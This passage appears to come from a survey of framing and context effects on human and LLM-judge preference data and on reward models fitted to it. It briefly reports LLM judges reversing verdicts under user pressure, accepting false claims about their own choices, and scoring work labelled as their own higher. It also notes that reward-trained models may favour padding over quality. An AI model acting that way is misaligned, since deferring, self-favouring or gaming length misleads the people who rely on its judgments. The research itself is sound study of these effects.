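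These are harm ratings of prompts, not choices between answers. Someone who rates a prompt 90 under one wording and 55 under another would still call it more harmful than a prompt rated 20. The shift would reverse a comparison only with a prompt rated between 55 and 90.

### Rewording an LLM judge's instructions

*JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 LLM judges by giving each one the same item under two wordings of the instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" As a control, it also repeated the identical prompt. If a judge gives the same verdict on 98% of repeats but only 92% of rewordings, rewording has lowered agreement by six percentage points.

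| Judge's task | Possible verdicts | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 5 | 18.1 points |
| The same ratings, grouped into high and low | 2 | 7.4 points |
| Decide whether a statement is correct | 2 | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two answers | 2 | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | 2 | 3.4 points |

Most of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more neighboring verdicts to slip into.

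When judges chose between two answers, rewording the task changed four or five more verdicts per hundred than repeating it did. The difference was 0.4 points for Gemma 4 31B and 13.1 for Llama 4 Scout. After allowing for similarities between models from the same developer, the researchers could not establish that the average difference exceeded two points, the smallest they considered important. They used only pairs on which people had clearly preferred one answer, so the effect may be larger on close pairs.

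Bellibatlu and colleagues used a program to check that both wordings asked for the same kind of verdict and that neither reversed the question. They did not have anyone independently assess whether the wordings meant the same thing, though they published all of them.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a larger effect. Two equivalent prompts produced different majority verdicts in 5 of 20 cases. But the 20 cases came from ten questions and two judges, and when two answers are nearly tied, the majority among 20 trials can change by chance.

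In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), a judge kept 92% of its verdicts on 299 conversations after the researchers changed the output format and told it to reason first. Some of the 8% that changed may be noise, since the comparison did not include a repeat of the original prompt.

Layout can change a model's verdict even when the words stay the same. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested eight models that, like Jev, return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Dividing a prompt into separate fields changed 6.9% of Kev 4B's verdicts, while resending an identical prompt changed none.

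### Changing what human comparers see

Experiments on people have mostly changed the criterion or the information shown. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare pairs of paths a vehicle took through a grid. Participants first learned the scoring rules, under which the vehicle lost points as it moved and gained many for reaching its goal.

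The researchers tried to steer people toward one of two standards, partial return or regret. Partial return is the total score on the path shown, and regret is how far the vehicle's decisions fell short of the best possible ones. A path that picks up a nearby coin while moving away from the goal can do well on partial return and badly on regret.

In one experiment, 124 people saw each path's partial return, its regret or neither number. Nobody told them to use the numbers, but their choices moved significantly toward whichever standard they saw. Participants could in principle have worked out the numbers from rules they already knew, but the calculation was difficult, so showing the numbers did more than change the wording.

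In another experiment, the researchers changed only the question, with nine people in each group.

| Question | Intended standard | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | None | Used for comparison |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Partial return | Small, significant shift toward it |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | No significant shift |

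The questions have different meanings, so someone who understands them should sometimes give different answers, and a shift in answers is not a framing effect. The effect of a new question can be hard to predict. In a follow-up experiment, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a version of the game with random outcomes and asked ten people which path they would prefer to start with. They hoped to make people consider where each path was likely to lead, but the only significant shift was toward regret.

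Training participants to calculate one of the standards had a stronger effect than changing the question. Their choices then followed that standard much more closely. In a different game, the training still had this effect for partial return but not for regret, perhaps because regret is more tiring to calculate.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend using such methods to make people's choices fit the model that a training algorithm assumes. This may produce more useful data, but the better fit is not evidence that people would have used that standard on their own.

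Telling annotators what their judgments are for may also affect those judgments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite research by Treiman and colleagues in which people judged differently when they believed an AI system would learn from their answers. Some overrode their own view to teach the system a norm.

### Citations on equivalent answers

Citations can influence a judge even when the rest of an answer's content stays the same. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) made 200 pairs of answers to questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several facts. Each pair had a plain answer and a version with the same content plus features such as source titles and citation markers. Judges saw the pairs in both orders and could declare a tie.

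GPT-5.5 chose the cited version 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9%, and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. A judge that ignored the citations would have called nearly every pair a tie, so the two lower figures do not mean that those judges were neutral.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the features separately. Source titles alone had one of the strongest effects. Neither extra length nor extra evidence text could explain the full preference. When judges chose the cited answer, they often described it as better supported or easier to verify.

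A source title can be a legitimate reason to prefer an answer, since it tells readers where to check a claim. As with length, the preference is a mistake if the judge was asked only about accuracy.

Citations can also make a judge less likely to choose an answer. Lukassen and colleagues added invented books, web addresses and quotations to answers and gave them to the Jev-like models. The typical model picked the better answer 66% of the time without citations, 81% when the worse answer had one and 41% when the better answer had one. Citations on the better answer also changed the verdicts of LLM judges released in 2026. Some of the references were implausible, so avoiding answers that contained them may have been sensible.

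### What instructions to ignore citations do

Developers often respond to such a bias by telling the judge to ignore the feature. Zhao and colleagues tried four increasingly strict instructions. The first warned the judge about citations, the second told it to ignore them and assess quality, the third told it to put correctness first, and the fourth required ties.

These instructions removed the preference for citations. On 100 pairs in which the cited answer was slightly less specific, GPT-5.5 chose it 50.5% of the time without a warning and never under the stricter instructions. Judges still recognized clear errors with at least 93% accuracy.

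The instructions made judgments worse when one answer was only moderately better. In another 100 pairs, both answers reached the correct conclusion, but the cited one left out or weakened a necessary step in the reasoning. Two human annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 of these pairs.

With no warning, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the plain answer every time, so these pairs showed no citation bias to correct. When the instructions put correctness first, Claude chose the plain answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79.0%, and both called the rest ties. Under the strictest instructions, the rate of choosing the plain answer fell to 2% for GPT-5.5, 11% for Claude and 15% for DeepSeek.

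Zhao and colleagues describe this as a loss of resolution, meaning the judge can no longer distinguish answers that differ in quality. But much of it may occur because the judge is following the changed criterion. If a judge must put correctness first and both answers are correct, a tie is defensible. The instructions removed the citation bias partly by telling the judge to disregard other qualities as well.

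A two-step procedure avoided most of the loss. The judge first converted each answer into a record of its conclusion and of how complete and specific its reasoning was, without source labels, and then compared the records. Across five judges, this procedure picked the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of cases and never picked the worse one. It cost more than five times as much as a single question. The judge also lists missing support in the first step, so some of the judging happens before the comparison.

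### Authors' names and claimed majorities

Labels that name an answer's author have shifted scores substantially in some tests. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini judged one another's writing under true and false names. The "Claude" label tended to raise scores and the "Gemini" label tended to lower them. In one comparison, Claude's score fell from 60% under its own name to 18% under Gemini's.

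Newer LLM judges seem less sensitive to names, at least when prompted to ignore them. Lukassen and colleagues replaced "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with model names, giving the worse answer a strong model's name and the better answer a weak model's. In a separate test, they added the claim that between 60% and 90% of people preferred the worse answer. They counted a bias only if the change clearly affected more than five verdicts per hundred beyond those that changed on repetition. None of the five LLM judges from 2026 showed a bias by this standard in either test.

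The Jev-like models were more susceptible. Model names biased three of the eight, and claimed majorities biased five. In response to a claimed majority, Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, changed 6 verdicts per hundred beyond chance, while two Jev-like models built from it changed 26 and 27. A true report that most people prefer an answer would help a judge predict human preferences, but the task here was to assess quality.

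Some verdicts change only because the prompt has an extra sentence. When Lukassen and colleagues added a note about an assistant's identity, such as its gender or religion, the typical Jev-like model changed no more verdicts than when the note called the assistant a software engineer. Without that neutral note for comparison, the researchers might have attributed those changes to the identity.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested labels that identify work as the judge's own or another language model's, without naming the model. Ten language models each chose sets of 20 story elements from the same list, then rated the sets from 1 to 7. Because the elements were already written, the judges could not use writing style to tell which model had chosen a set. The researchers labeled every set, and half of the labels were false.

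The same set scored 0.43 points higher when labeled "own" than when labeled "other", whoever had chosen it, and all ten judges showed this difference. Compared with their scores for unlabeled sets, six judges scored "own" sets higher and "other" sets lower. GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other" sets, while Claude Opus 4.7 only raised its scores for "own" sets.

Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, rated from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.20 and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12. These were ratings of single proposals, so they do not show how often the label would reverse a choice between two. An effect of this size could decide a close comparison if only one answer had the "own" label.

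Developers can avoid the problem by hiding authorship, as Arena does until a visitor has voted, but a judge may still recognize an author from the writing.

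## What these effects do to a fitted preference model

When the way answers are presented influences the verdicts, it also affects the scores in a Bradley–Terry model fitted to those verdicts. If the influence favors each answer in a pair equally often, the gaps between scores come out too small. An influence that consistently favors one kind of answer raises the scores of those answers.

### Random order shrinks the gaps

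Showing answers in random order removes the lean, but the fitted gaps are still too small. In the earlier example, with a true gap of 0.5 and a position term of b = 1, A's average win rate is 60% instead of 62%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.40. The average falls because being first adds 20 percentage points to A's win rate, while being second subtracts 24. These amounts differ because win rates change more slowly the further they are from 50%.

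| True gap | Fitted gap, b = 1 | Fitted gap, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 2.61 | 1.83 |

Small gaps shrink by a larger proportion than big ones, so the gaps between neighboring answers no longer sum to the gap between the best and worst. For example, if seven answers are spaced 0.5 apart, the best leads the worst by 3. At b = 1, the six gaps between neighbors sum to 2.37, but a direct comparison of the best and worst gives 2.61. Cai and colleagues prove that if a judge has any position effect and compares three answers with one another, then except for rare combinations of scores, no Bradley–Terry scores match all the averaged win rates.

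They add that the best fit may still be close. For three answers with true scores of 0, 1.5 and 3, the best-fitting scores predict each averaged win rate to within about 0.6 percentage points when b = 1 and about 2 points when b = 2. Averaging the two orders never reverses a pair, because the answer with the higher true score still wins more than 50% of the time.

The shrinkage does more harm when b varies between tasks. A gap of 1.5 on a task where b = 2 is fitted as 0.73, smaller than a gap of 1 on a task with no position effect. The shrinkage varies even more between judges. With the position terms that Zhang and colleagues estimated, the fitted gap between two close answers would be about 99% of the true gap for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 73% for GPT-4o mini and 4% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Shrinkage also makes small leads harder to detect. If it lowers A's average win rate from 62% to 60%, detecting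 A's lead of 0.5 takes about 1.6 times as many votes.

Averaging log-odds avoids the shrinkage and recovers the gap of 0.5 exactly, as does fitting a position term if b is constant. But both methods need a record of which answer came first, and a dataset that stores only "chosen" and "rejected" answers doesn't have one.

Near-copies distort the gaps in the opposite direction, because votes between them are more decisive than their scores imply. Reward-model data often mix pairs from one model with pairs from different models. Bakshi and colleagues found that verdicts on pairs from the same model were 1.17 times as decisive (interval 1.08 to 1.24) in a dataset of human preferences between summaries, but the effect did not hold up in the training portion alone. They suggest that reward models may inherit the distortion seen on Arena, but leave this as a hypothesis because a reward model scores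 each answer to a particular prompt rather than a model across many prompts.

### Length becomes part of the score

Suppose annotators' preference for longer answers adds 0.4 to an answer's log-odds for every hundred words. Answer X has a quality of 1.0 and is 200 words long, and answer Y has a quality of 0.6 and is 400 words long. The fitted model gives X a score of 1.8 and Y 2.2, so Y wins 60% of the time even though X is better.

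More votes of this kind make the estimate look more certain without correcting it. The true quality gap is 0.4 in X's favor, but the model estimates a lead of about 0.4 for Y. Between 100 and 10,000 votes, that estimate stays the same while its standard error falls from 0.2 to 0.02.

The error can grow when developers use the reward model to train a language model. If the reward model has learned that scores rise linearly with length, padding X from 200 to 600 words raises X's score by 1.6. Annotators might dislike a 600-word answer, but the reward model can't reflect that if its training data contained few answers that long. Adding words is also easier than improving an argument, so training may favor padding.

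### The influence of absent answers

When developers split a ranking into pairs, the other answers in the ranking may still have influenced the order of each pair. Suppose annotators who see only A and B choose each half the time. Adding a decoy for A gives 57% of choices to A, 41% to B and 2% to the decoy, as in an earlier example. If annotators rank A above B in the same proportion, A wins 58% of their pairs, and the fitted model scores A 0.33 higher than B. With an equally strong decoy for B instead, the model would score B 0.33 higher.

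The final score therefore depends on how often each decoy appears. If 80% of the sets contain A's decoy and 20% contain B's, A's fitted lead is about 0.20. The stored pairs don't show that this lead came from the other answers. The decoy effect in this example is invented, and it is larger than the only comparable measurement, a shift of 0.10 that Bakshi and colleagues found when they tested LLM judges with near-copies.

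### How a new option can change the winner

A third option can also change what a fitted model favors even when every individual verdict stays the same. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) shows this with simulated voters choosing a favorite color. Two fifths of the voters rank red first, green second and blue third. The other three fifths rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue therefore beats both red and green by 60% to 40%.

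To build each dataset, the researchers drew two colors and one voter at random 2,048 times, recording the voter's choice each time. They then trained a reward model and used it to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a color. Gemma almost always answered blue when the data contained only red and blue, but almost always answered red when green was included.

A Bradley–Terry fit to the voters' win rates shows why.

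| Pair | Voters who choose the first color | Win rate implied by the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Red against blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red against green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue against green | 60% | 78% |

The fit matches each color's total number of wins, but it can't match the results of every pair. Red beats green so often that its total is higher than blue's, so the fit puts red ahead even though most voters prefer blue to red. The result depends on how often the developers collect each pair. If voters saw red against green and blue against green each half as often as red against blue, red and blue would have equal scores. If they saw the pairs with green even less often, blue would lead.

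This comes from combining the votes of people who disagree. It is not a context effect as defined here, since no voter changes their mind about red and blue. Data from real annotators could contain both problems, and the fitted scores alone would not show which one had changed the winner.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues propose replacing the score with a maximal lottery. This rule gives each option a probability, chosen so that no other set of probabilities would beat this set in a majority vote. If one option beats each of the others, the lottery always picks it. A language model trained with a method that approximates this rule answered blue whether or not green was in the data.

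The experiment used one-word answers and simulated voters, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is. The lottery is computed from pairwise verdicts, so it can't correct verdicts that depend on context. Maura-Rivero and colleagues note that developers would still have to deal with position bias.

### Reward models trained on swapped labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested how reward models respond to wrong labels. Choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has switched their choice, motivated the study. Wu took 160,800 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, and swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of them. Wu used two small reward models, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion), and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

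Swapping 16% of the labels halved DeBERTa's average margin, which is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. For Gemma 2, the margin halved at 33%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the chosen answer scored higher, changed much less. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%, and reached chance only at 50%.

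Swapped labels shrink the margin before they reduce accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which answer leads. If A truly wins 62% of the time and a fifth of the labels are swapped at random, A still wins 57%, and it keeps a lead until half of the labels are wrong. By the same arithmetic, the fitted gap should halve at a swap rate of about 25% for close pairs and 15% for pairs with a gap of 3. Gemma 2 tolerated more swapped labels than that. Wu suggests that larger models may tolerate more wrong labels, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

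A small drop in accuracy can hide larger changes in a model's preferences. DeBERTa trained with 10% of labels swapped and DeBERTa trained with none swapped preferred different outputs on 11% of test pairs. Statistical tests could detect even this much swapping, but they required several trained models and, for comparison, one trained on unswapped labels, which developers usually don't have.

Which labels were wrong also mattered. Wu swapped 30% of the labels in two further ways, choosing either the pairs with the largest margins or those with the smallest. Swapping the large-margin pairs left most of the signal intact, while swapping the small-margin pairs nearly destroyed it in both models. DeBERTa's preferences changed on 23% of test pairs after the large-margin swap and 40% after the small-margin swap. This matters for context effects because they also change verdicts mostly on close pairs.

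As more labels were swapped, DeBERTa's scores tracked length more closely. The correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16 with unswapped labels and 0.29 with 30% swapped. At 50%, the scores bunched together near zero and the ordinary correlation was 0.15, but the rank correlation reached 0.39. Half-swapped labels contain no information about which answer people preferred, so this ordering probably came from the model or the training process.

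Wu then used the reward models for best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. For each of 200 prompts, a Gemma model wrote 64 answers. Each reward model chose from between 1 and 64 of them, and the model trained on unswapped labels graded the choices. Selection raised the grade by 0.335 when the reward model was trained on unswapped labels, but did no better than picking at random when half of the labels were swapped.

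All the reward models, including the one trained on half-swapped labels, gave their chosen answers higher scores as N increased. This is expected, since the highest of 64 scores is usually greater than the highest of 4. A developer who looked only at those scores would wrongly conclude that the answers were steadily improving. The grades are also imperfect, because the grading model's scores rise with answer length, so the test can't reveal faults that all the models share.

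### Why random swaps are only a partial substitute

Random label swaps resemble a position effect in balanced data, since both pull win rates toward 50% without changing which answer leads. But a position effect acts mainly on close pairs, so a single swap rate can't represent it for all pairs. With b = 1, showing the answers in random order changes the win rate of a nearly tied pair as much as swapping 11% of its labels would. For a pair with a gap of 3, the change is equivalent to swapping only 2%.

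A preference for longer answers or a frequent decoy differs more from random label swaps, because it shifts judgments of particular answers in one direction. It can reverse the fitted order of two answers. With enough data, random swaps can do this only if they affect more than half of the labels. Wu similarly argues that methods for correcting independent noise don't address the structure of errors caused by framing and context.

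Wu's test labels were also free of the added errors. In practice, developers usually test on judgments held out from the same annotators, which contain the same context effects as the training data. A reward model that has learned the annotators' preference for longer outputs will predict those judgments better, so its accuracy may rise while its scores become a worse measure of quality.

The 16% and 33% figures aren't thresholds for other datasets either. Even before the swaps, HH-RLHF contained disagreement that Wu estimates as equivalent to 10% to 15% noise. Many reward models in commercial use are also much larger than the two in the experiment.

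### Cycles in judges' preferences

Most of the inconsistent preferences that Xu and colleagues found on AlpacaEval involved ties rather than strict cycles, in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They treated an average preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie and counted cases such as A tying with B, B tying with C, but A beating C. When ties were not allowed, GPT-4 Turbo's inconsistency rate for closely matched models fell from 8.5% to 2.9%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate was 2% or less.

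A position effect can create the cases with ties even if the judge's underlying preferences are transitive. Suppose A leads B by 0.5, B leads C by 0.5, and b = 3. Averaged over both orders, A beats B 52.3% of the time and B beats C equally often, so both pairs count as ties. A beats C 55.1% of the time, which counts as a win. A position effect can't produce a strict cycle, because averaging both orders never reverses which output is preferred.

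Xu and colleagues also sorted the 805 prompts by whether all three of GPT-4 Turbo's preferences stayed the same when the order of the answers changed. On the 217 prompts where they did, there was one inconsistent case. On the other 588, there were 67, or 22 without the allowance for ties. Nearly all the inconsistent cases were thus on prompts where order affected a preference. Order sensitivity may not have caused all of them, since three answers of similar quality make both order effects and cycles more likely.

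Changing the instructions gives some evidence that the two can come apart.

| Instructions to GPT-4 Turbo | Prompts with no order reversals | Inconsistent cases | Without the allowance for ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose directly | 217 | 68 | 23 |
| Choose using a checklist | 227 | 64 | 23 |
| Reason first, then choose | 301 | 153 | 47 |
| Reason first, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 92 |

Reasoning before judging made GPT-4 Turbo less sensitive to order but doubled the number of inconsistent cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge may use different criteria for different pairs when the answers are close. Alternatively, reasoning may make each verdict more extreme, so that opposite verdicts in the two orders average to almost exactly 50% and create more ties.

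Other studies also find few strict cycles. Zarei and colleagues examined sets of three summaries for which the judge's verdicts all stayed the same when the summaries swapped positions. At most 1.7% of these sets contained a cycle, and four of the eight combinations of judge and layout had none. The analysis excluded many sets because of position effects, so the figure describes only the judges' more stable preferences.

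A cycle can still cause trouble in training when it occurs. In another simulation by Maura-Rivero and colleagues, three equal groups of voters had preferences that formed a cycle between red, green and blue. A Bradley–Terry model should give all three colors the same score, but random variation in training left one slightly ahead, and the language model then output that color every time. The model trained to approximate a maximal lottery output each color about a third of the time.

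### Stable rankings from unstable verdicts

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that unstable verdicts are weak evidence of how well a judge ranks things. Under the Bradley–Terry model, reversing a verdict changes the log-likelihood, which measures how well the scores fit the data, by the gap between the two texts' scores. Most reversals happen on close pairs, where they damage the ranking least.

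Six small and medium-sized judges compared 200 school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality, with every pair shown in both orders. On readability, Gemma 3 4B chose the same text in both orders on only 22% of pairs. Its ranking still had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, almost the same as the 0.69 for GPT-5.4 nano, which was consistent on 78% of pairs. When Gemma 3 4B changed its verdict, it practically always favored the first text, so showing both orders canceled this bias and left the easier text ahead on the pairs it could tell apart.

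Across the 12 combinations of judge and task, overall consistency was not a statistically reliable predictor of how well the ranking matched people's. Consistency on the quarter of pairs that people had ranked furthest apart predicted it strongly, with a correlation of 0.90. No judge produced a strict cycle.

This is a good defense of rankings that combine many comparisons of items that differ widely in quality. It also applies to Arena, where correcting for related models hardly changes the order. But it holds only for effects that cancel out. A judge that always favors longer answers can produce a stable ranking that is wrong about quality. Brocai and Becker say that their results don't show bias to be harmless.

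The defense is weaker for reward models. A leaderboard ranks a few dozen models, each with thousands of votes, while a reward model has to score individual answers, many of which annotators have compared only once or never. In best-of-N selection, the candidates are usually answers from one model to the same prompt, so many of them are close in quality. The order of the answers or a third option is most likely to decide the verdict on these close pairs.

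Wu found that wrong labels on close pairs did the most harm, which seems to contradict Brocai and Becker. One reason is that Wu reversed every label in the closest 30% of pairs, whereas a judge that can't decide between two answers will still pick the better one about half the time. The studies also measured different outcomes. A judge can rank 200 essays fairly well without separating those in the middle, but a reward model that can't separate similar answers is of little use to a developer choosing among them. Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more for rankings too, as leaderboards increasingly compare models of nearly equal ability.

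## Whether a fixed preference lies behind the verdicts

A reward model gives each answer one score, as if annotators already had a view of the answers before being asked. Context effects are the main evidence against this assumption, but they prove less than they may seem to.

### What a changed verdict proves

The argument from context effects has three premises:

1. If a verdict reports a preference that the judge already holds, then, apart from noise, the judge will give the same verdict under any two presentations that differ in nothing relevant.
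2. Some presentations differ in nothing relevant, such as the same two answers shown in opposite orders.
3. Judges give different verdicts under such presentations, more often than noise can explain.

It follows that those verdicts do not simply report a preference that the judge already holds.

There is strong evidence that verdicts differ for many LLM judges, but much weaker evidence for people, whose average preference for one side of the screen is small. The claim that nothing relevant has changed is a judgment about what the annotation is for, so more votes cannot settle it. That claim is hard to dispute when a program assigns the order at random, because an answer's position then carries no information about its quality, but easier to dispute when a third answer appears or the wording changes.

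The conclusion also fits two very different accounts that predict the same votes. An annotator might pick A 82% of the time when A comes first and 38% when it comes second. That annotator may mildly prefer A, but the order distorts how they report it. Or they may have no preference until asked, and then form one that depends partly on which answer came first.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment on coffee mugs that raises the same difficulty. Students who had just received a mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. Being told you own a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much, but this does not show whether $7.12 is too high, $3.12 is too low, or neither is the true value.

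### Choices that annotators did not recognize

In the original choice blindness experiment, published in 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues had people choose between two faces and then secretly switched their choices. People noticed only 13% of the switches at the time.

Wu adapted the experiment to AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After ten of these choices, a new page showed one answer and asked the participant to justify in writing why they had chosen it. Four of the ten pages showed the answer the participant had rejected, under a heading that said they had selected it. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed by Wu's measure, and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

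Language models then sorted the justifications by which answer they described.

| Justification | Number of swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that this was not the chosen answer | 18 | 9% |
| Describes the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Describes the rejected answer on the page | 42 | 21% |
| Too vague to match either | 71 | 35.5% |

Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the participant explicitly said so. Criticizing the answer on the page was not enough. Of the 111 justifications that did not mention a swap but clearly matched one answer, 62% matched the original choice. Those participants had kept some of their reasons for choosing it. Some may have noticed the swap without complaining, since nine people who never objected described the manipulation in a later questionnaire.

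Participants who failed to notice a swap may still have had a preference, just as someone can prefer one of two similar wines and not notice ten minutes later that the waiter has poured the other. Wu did not ask participants to judge the same pairs again, which would have tested whether their preferences were stable, and lists this as future work. The 91% figure is also not an error rate for preference data, because the swaps came after participants had chosen, and ordinary annotation involves no swaps.

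The study is better evidence that written justifications are unreliable. In 42 cases, people defended their choice by describing the answer they had turned down. Wu cites other research suggesting that false feedback can also change later choices. After experimenters switched people's choices between faces, the altered preferences carried over when they chose again.

### Misattributed and repeated verdicts from LLM judges

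Wu gave fifteen LLM judges a similar test on 200 pairs. After each verdict, Wu referred to the rejected answer as the judge's choice and asked what made it stronger. Nine judges accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

The judge's first reply was still in the prompt, so it could detect the error by rereading. When Wu had judges give their first verdict without reasons, acceptance of the false claim rose significantly in four of the fifteen judges. The largest reported rise was DeepSeek-R1's, from 1.5% to 51.7%. Six judges caught nearly every error with or without reasons. Wu also found that judges accepted the false claim more readily when their preference was "weak", but this label meant that the judge had disagreed with the human annotator, not that its own choice was close.

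Judges changed their verdicts much more often under open pressure. Wu correctly stated the judge's choice, said the other answer was much better, and asked the judge to reconsider. Across the thirteen judges with valid results, the median rate of switching was 91%.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, found a similar contrast in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Each model judged 100 pairs, with settings that removed most random variation. Repeating the same prompt changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and a neutral request to reconsider changed none. When the researchers argued for the answer the judge had rejected, 49% of verdicts reversed, and 74% reversed when they claimed that experts disagreed with the judge.

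In a second version, the researchers chose which answer to argue for without regard to the judge's verdict. Only 19% of verdicts then changed. The challenges made the verdicts less stable but did not move the judges closer overall to the answer the researchers argued for.

These tests mainly measure whether a judge can find its earlier verdict and whether it defers to a user. A judge might defer even if it has a clear preference, or might repeat the same verdict every time without having one, because its settings remove randomness.

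### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Having a person rate the same answer twice is a more direct test of stability. PRISM contains some accidental repeats, because participants sometimes typed the same thing again and got the same reply. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person, and in 136 pairs (20%) the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They then kept only the pairs with an identical prompt, answer and model, which left 44.

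One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 cases into four categories and proposed a treatment for each.

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The person has no preference and answers because the task requires it | 25 | Exclude or give less weight |
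| Constructed preference | The person forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The person misreads the answer or misunderstands the task | 4 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
| Genuine preference | The person has a real view, which may still be unsettled | 1 | Use for training |

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random over time. Ghafouri and colleagues consider the greeting an example because they could think of no preference that would explain such different scores. One person gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The researchers classed this as a constructed preference because the reply could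 seem either balanced or evasive. They suspected careless reading when a reply that merely repeated the user's words received scores of 47 and 1.

The percentages in these categories do not describe annotators in general, because the researchers selected all 44 cases for having a gap of at least 15 points. They acknowledge that the analysis cannot show how common non-attitudes are among consistent ratings. The cases are also not all independent, since three ratings of one greeting can form three pairs.

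Ghafouri and colleagues also assigned the categories by judgment, using the type of content as a guide. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes. They see this pattern as support for their categories, but it partly follows from how they assigned them.

Differences in context may also explain some of the changes. Because PRISM showed several opening answers together, the same greeting could have appeared beside different competitors. Some repeated exchanges, such as thanking the model for its advice, probably came from the middle of different conversations, and a participant could reasonably rate an identical reply differently after a helpful exchange than after a frustrating one. A proper test would repeat the whole screen, including the competing answers and the earlier conversation.

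Ghafouri and colleagues also compared annotators in PluriHarms, the dataset of harm ratings in which they had tested rewording. The less consistent half rated harm 13 points lower on average. For 18.6% of prompts, removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. Some of this could come from the scale, because people who rate almost everything near 100 have little room to be inconsistent. But filtering for consistency can still change the overall result, not just make it more precise.

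### A true preference with removable bias

When developers correct for order or length, they usually assume that each verdict combines a preference with a bias that they can subtract. The economist Charles Plott defended the idea of stable preferences in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996). Under his discovered preference hypothesis, people make biased choices when a task is new, but with enough practice and incentive their choices come to reflect stable preferences.

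If this holds for annotators, context effects should shrink as annotators gain experience. But annotation may not offer the right kind of experience. Unlike a shopper who has to drink the coffee they chose, an annotator who picks the worse answer never has to rely on it.

The evidence from other tasks is mixed at best. Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a consistent person chooses between gambles. In *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, Sugden (2024) recalls experiments he ran with colleagues in which people often kept violating the theory despite repeated practice with real rewards.

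The psychologist Daniel Kahneman objected that Plott used psychology to explain only the errors, as if consistent choices needed no explanation. He compared choice to vision, where people overestimate distances in fog because they treat blur as a sign of distance, though the same cue helps them judge correctly in other conditions. Similarly, an annotator may treat a detailed answer as a sign of careful work. If that habit produces both good and bad verdicts, subtracting the "bias" would also remove part of how the annotator judges quality.

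Kahneman still thought that people often have a true preference, in a weaker sense. In emails to Sugden in 2015, he argued that people can often tell which of their conflicting answers better represents them. His example was someone who has lost either a theater ticket or the same amount of cash and must decide whether to buy a ticket. In informal tests, people who answered about the lost ticket first often changed their minds after considering the lost cash, while people who answered in the opposite order kept their first answer. But when Kahneman showed people their conflicting answers about the disease that would kill 600, they could not say which one to keep. He accepted that in such cases there may be no true preference.

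Researchers could try the same approach with annotators by showing them their conflicting verdicts on a pair and asking which one they stand by. If most people settle on the same answer regardless of how the researchers present the conflict, there is a considered preference to recover. Sugden doubts this would happen reliably, because people's views about which context reveals their true self may also depend on context.

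### Preferences formed while answering

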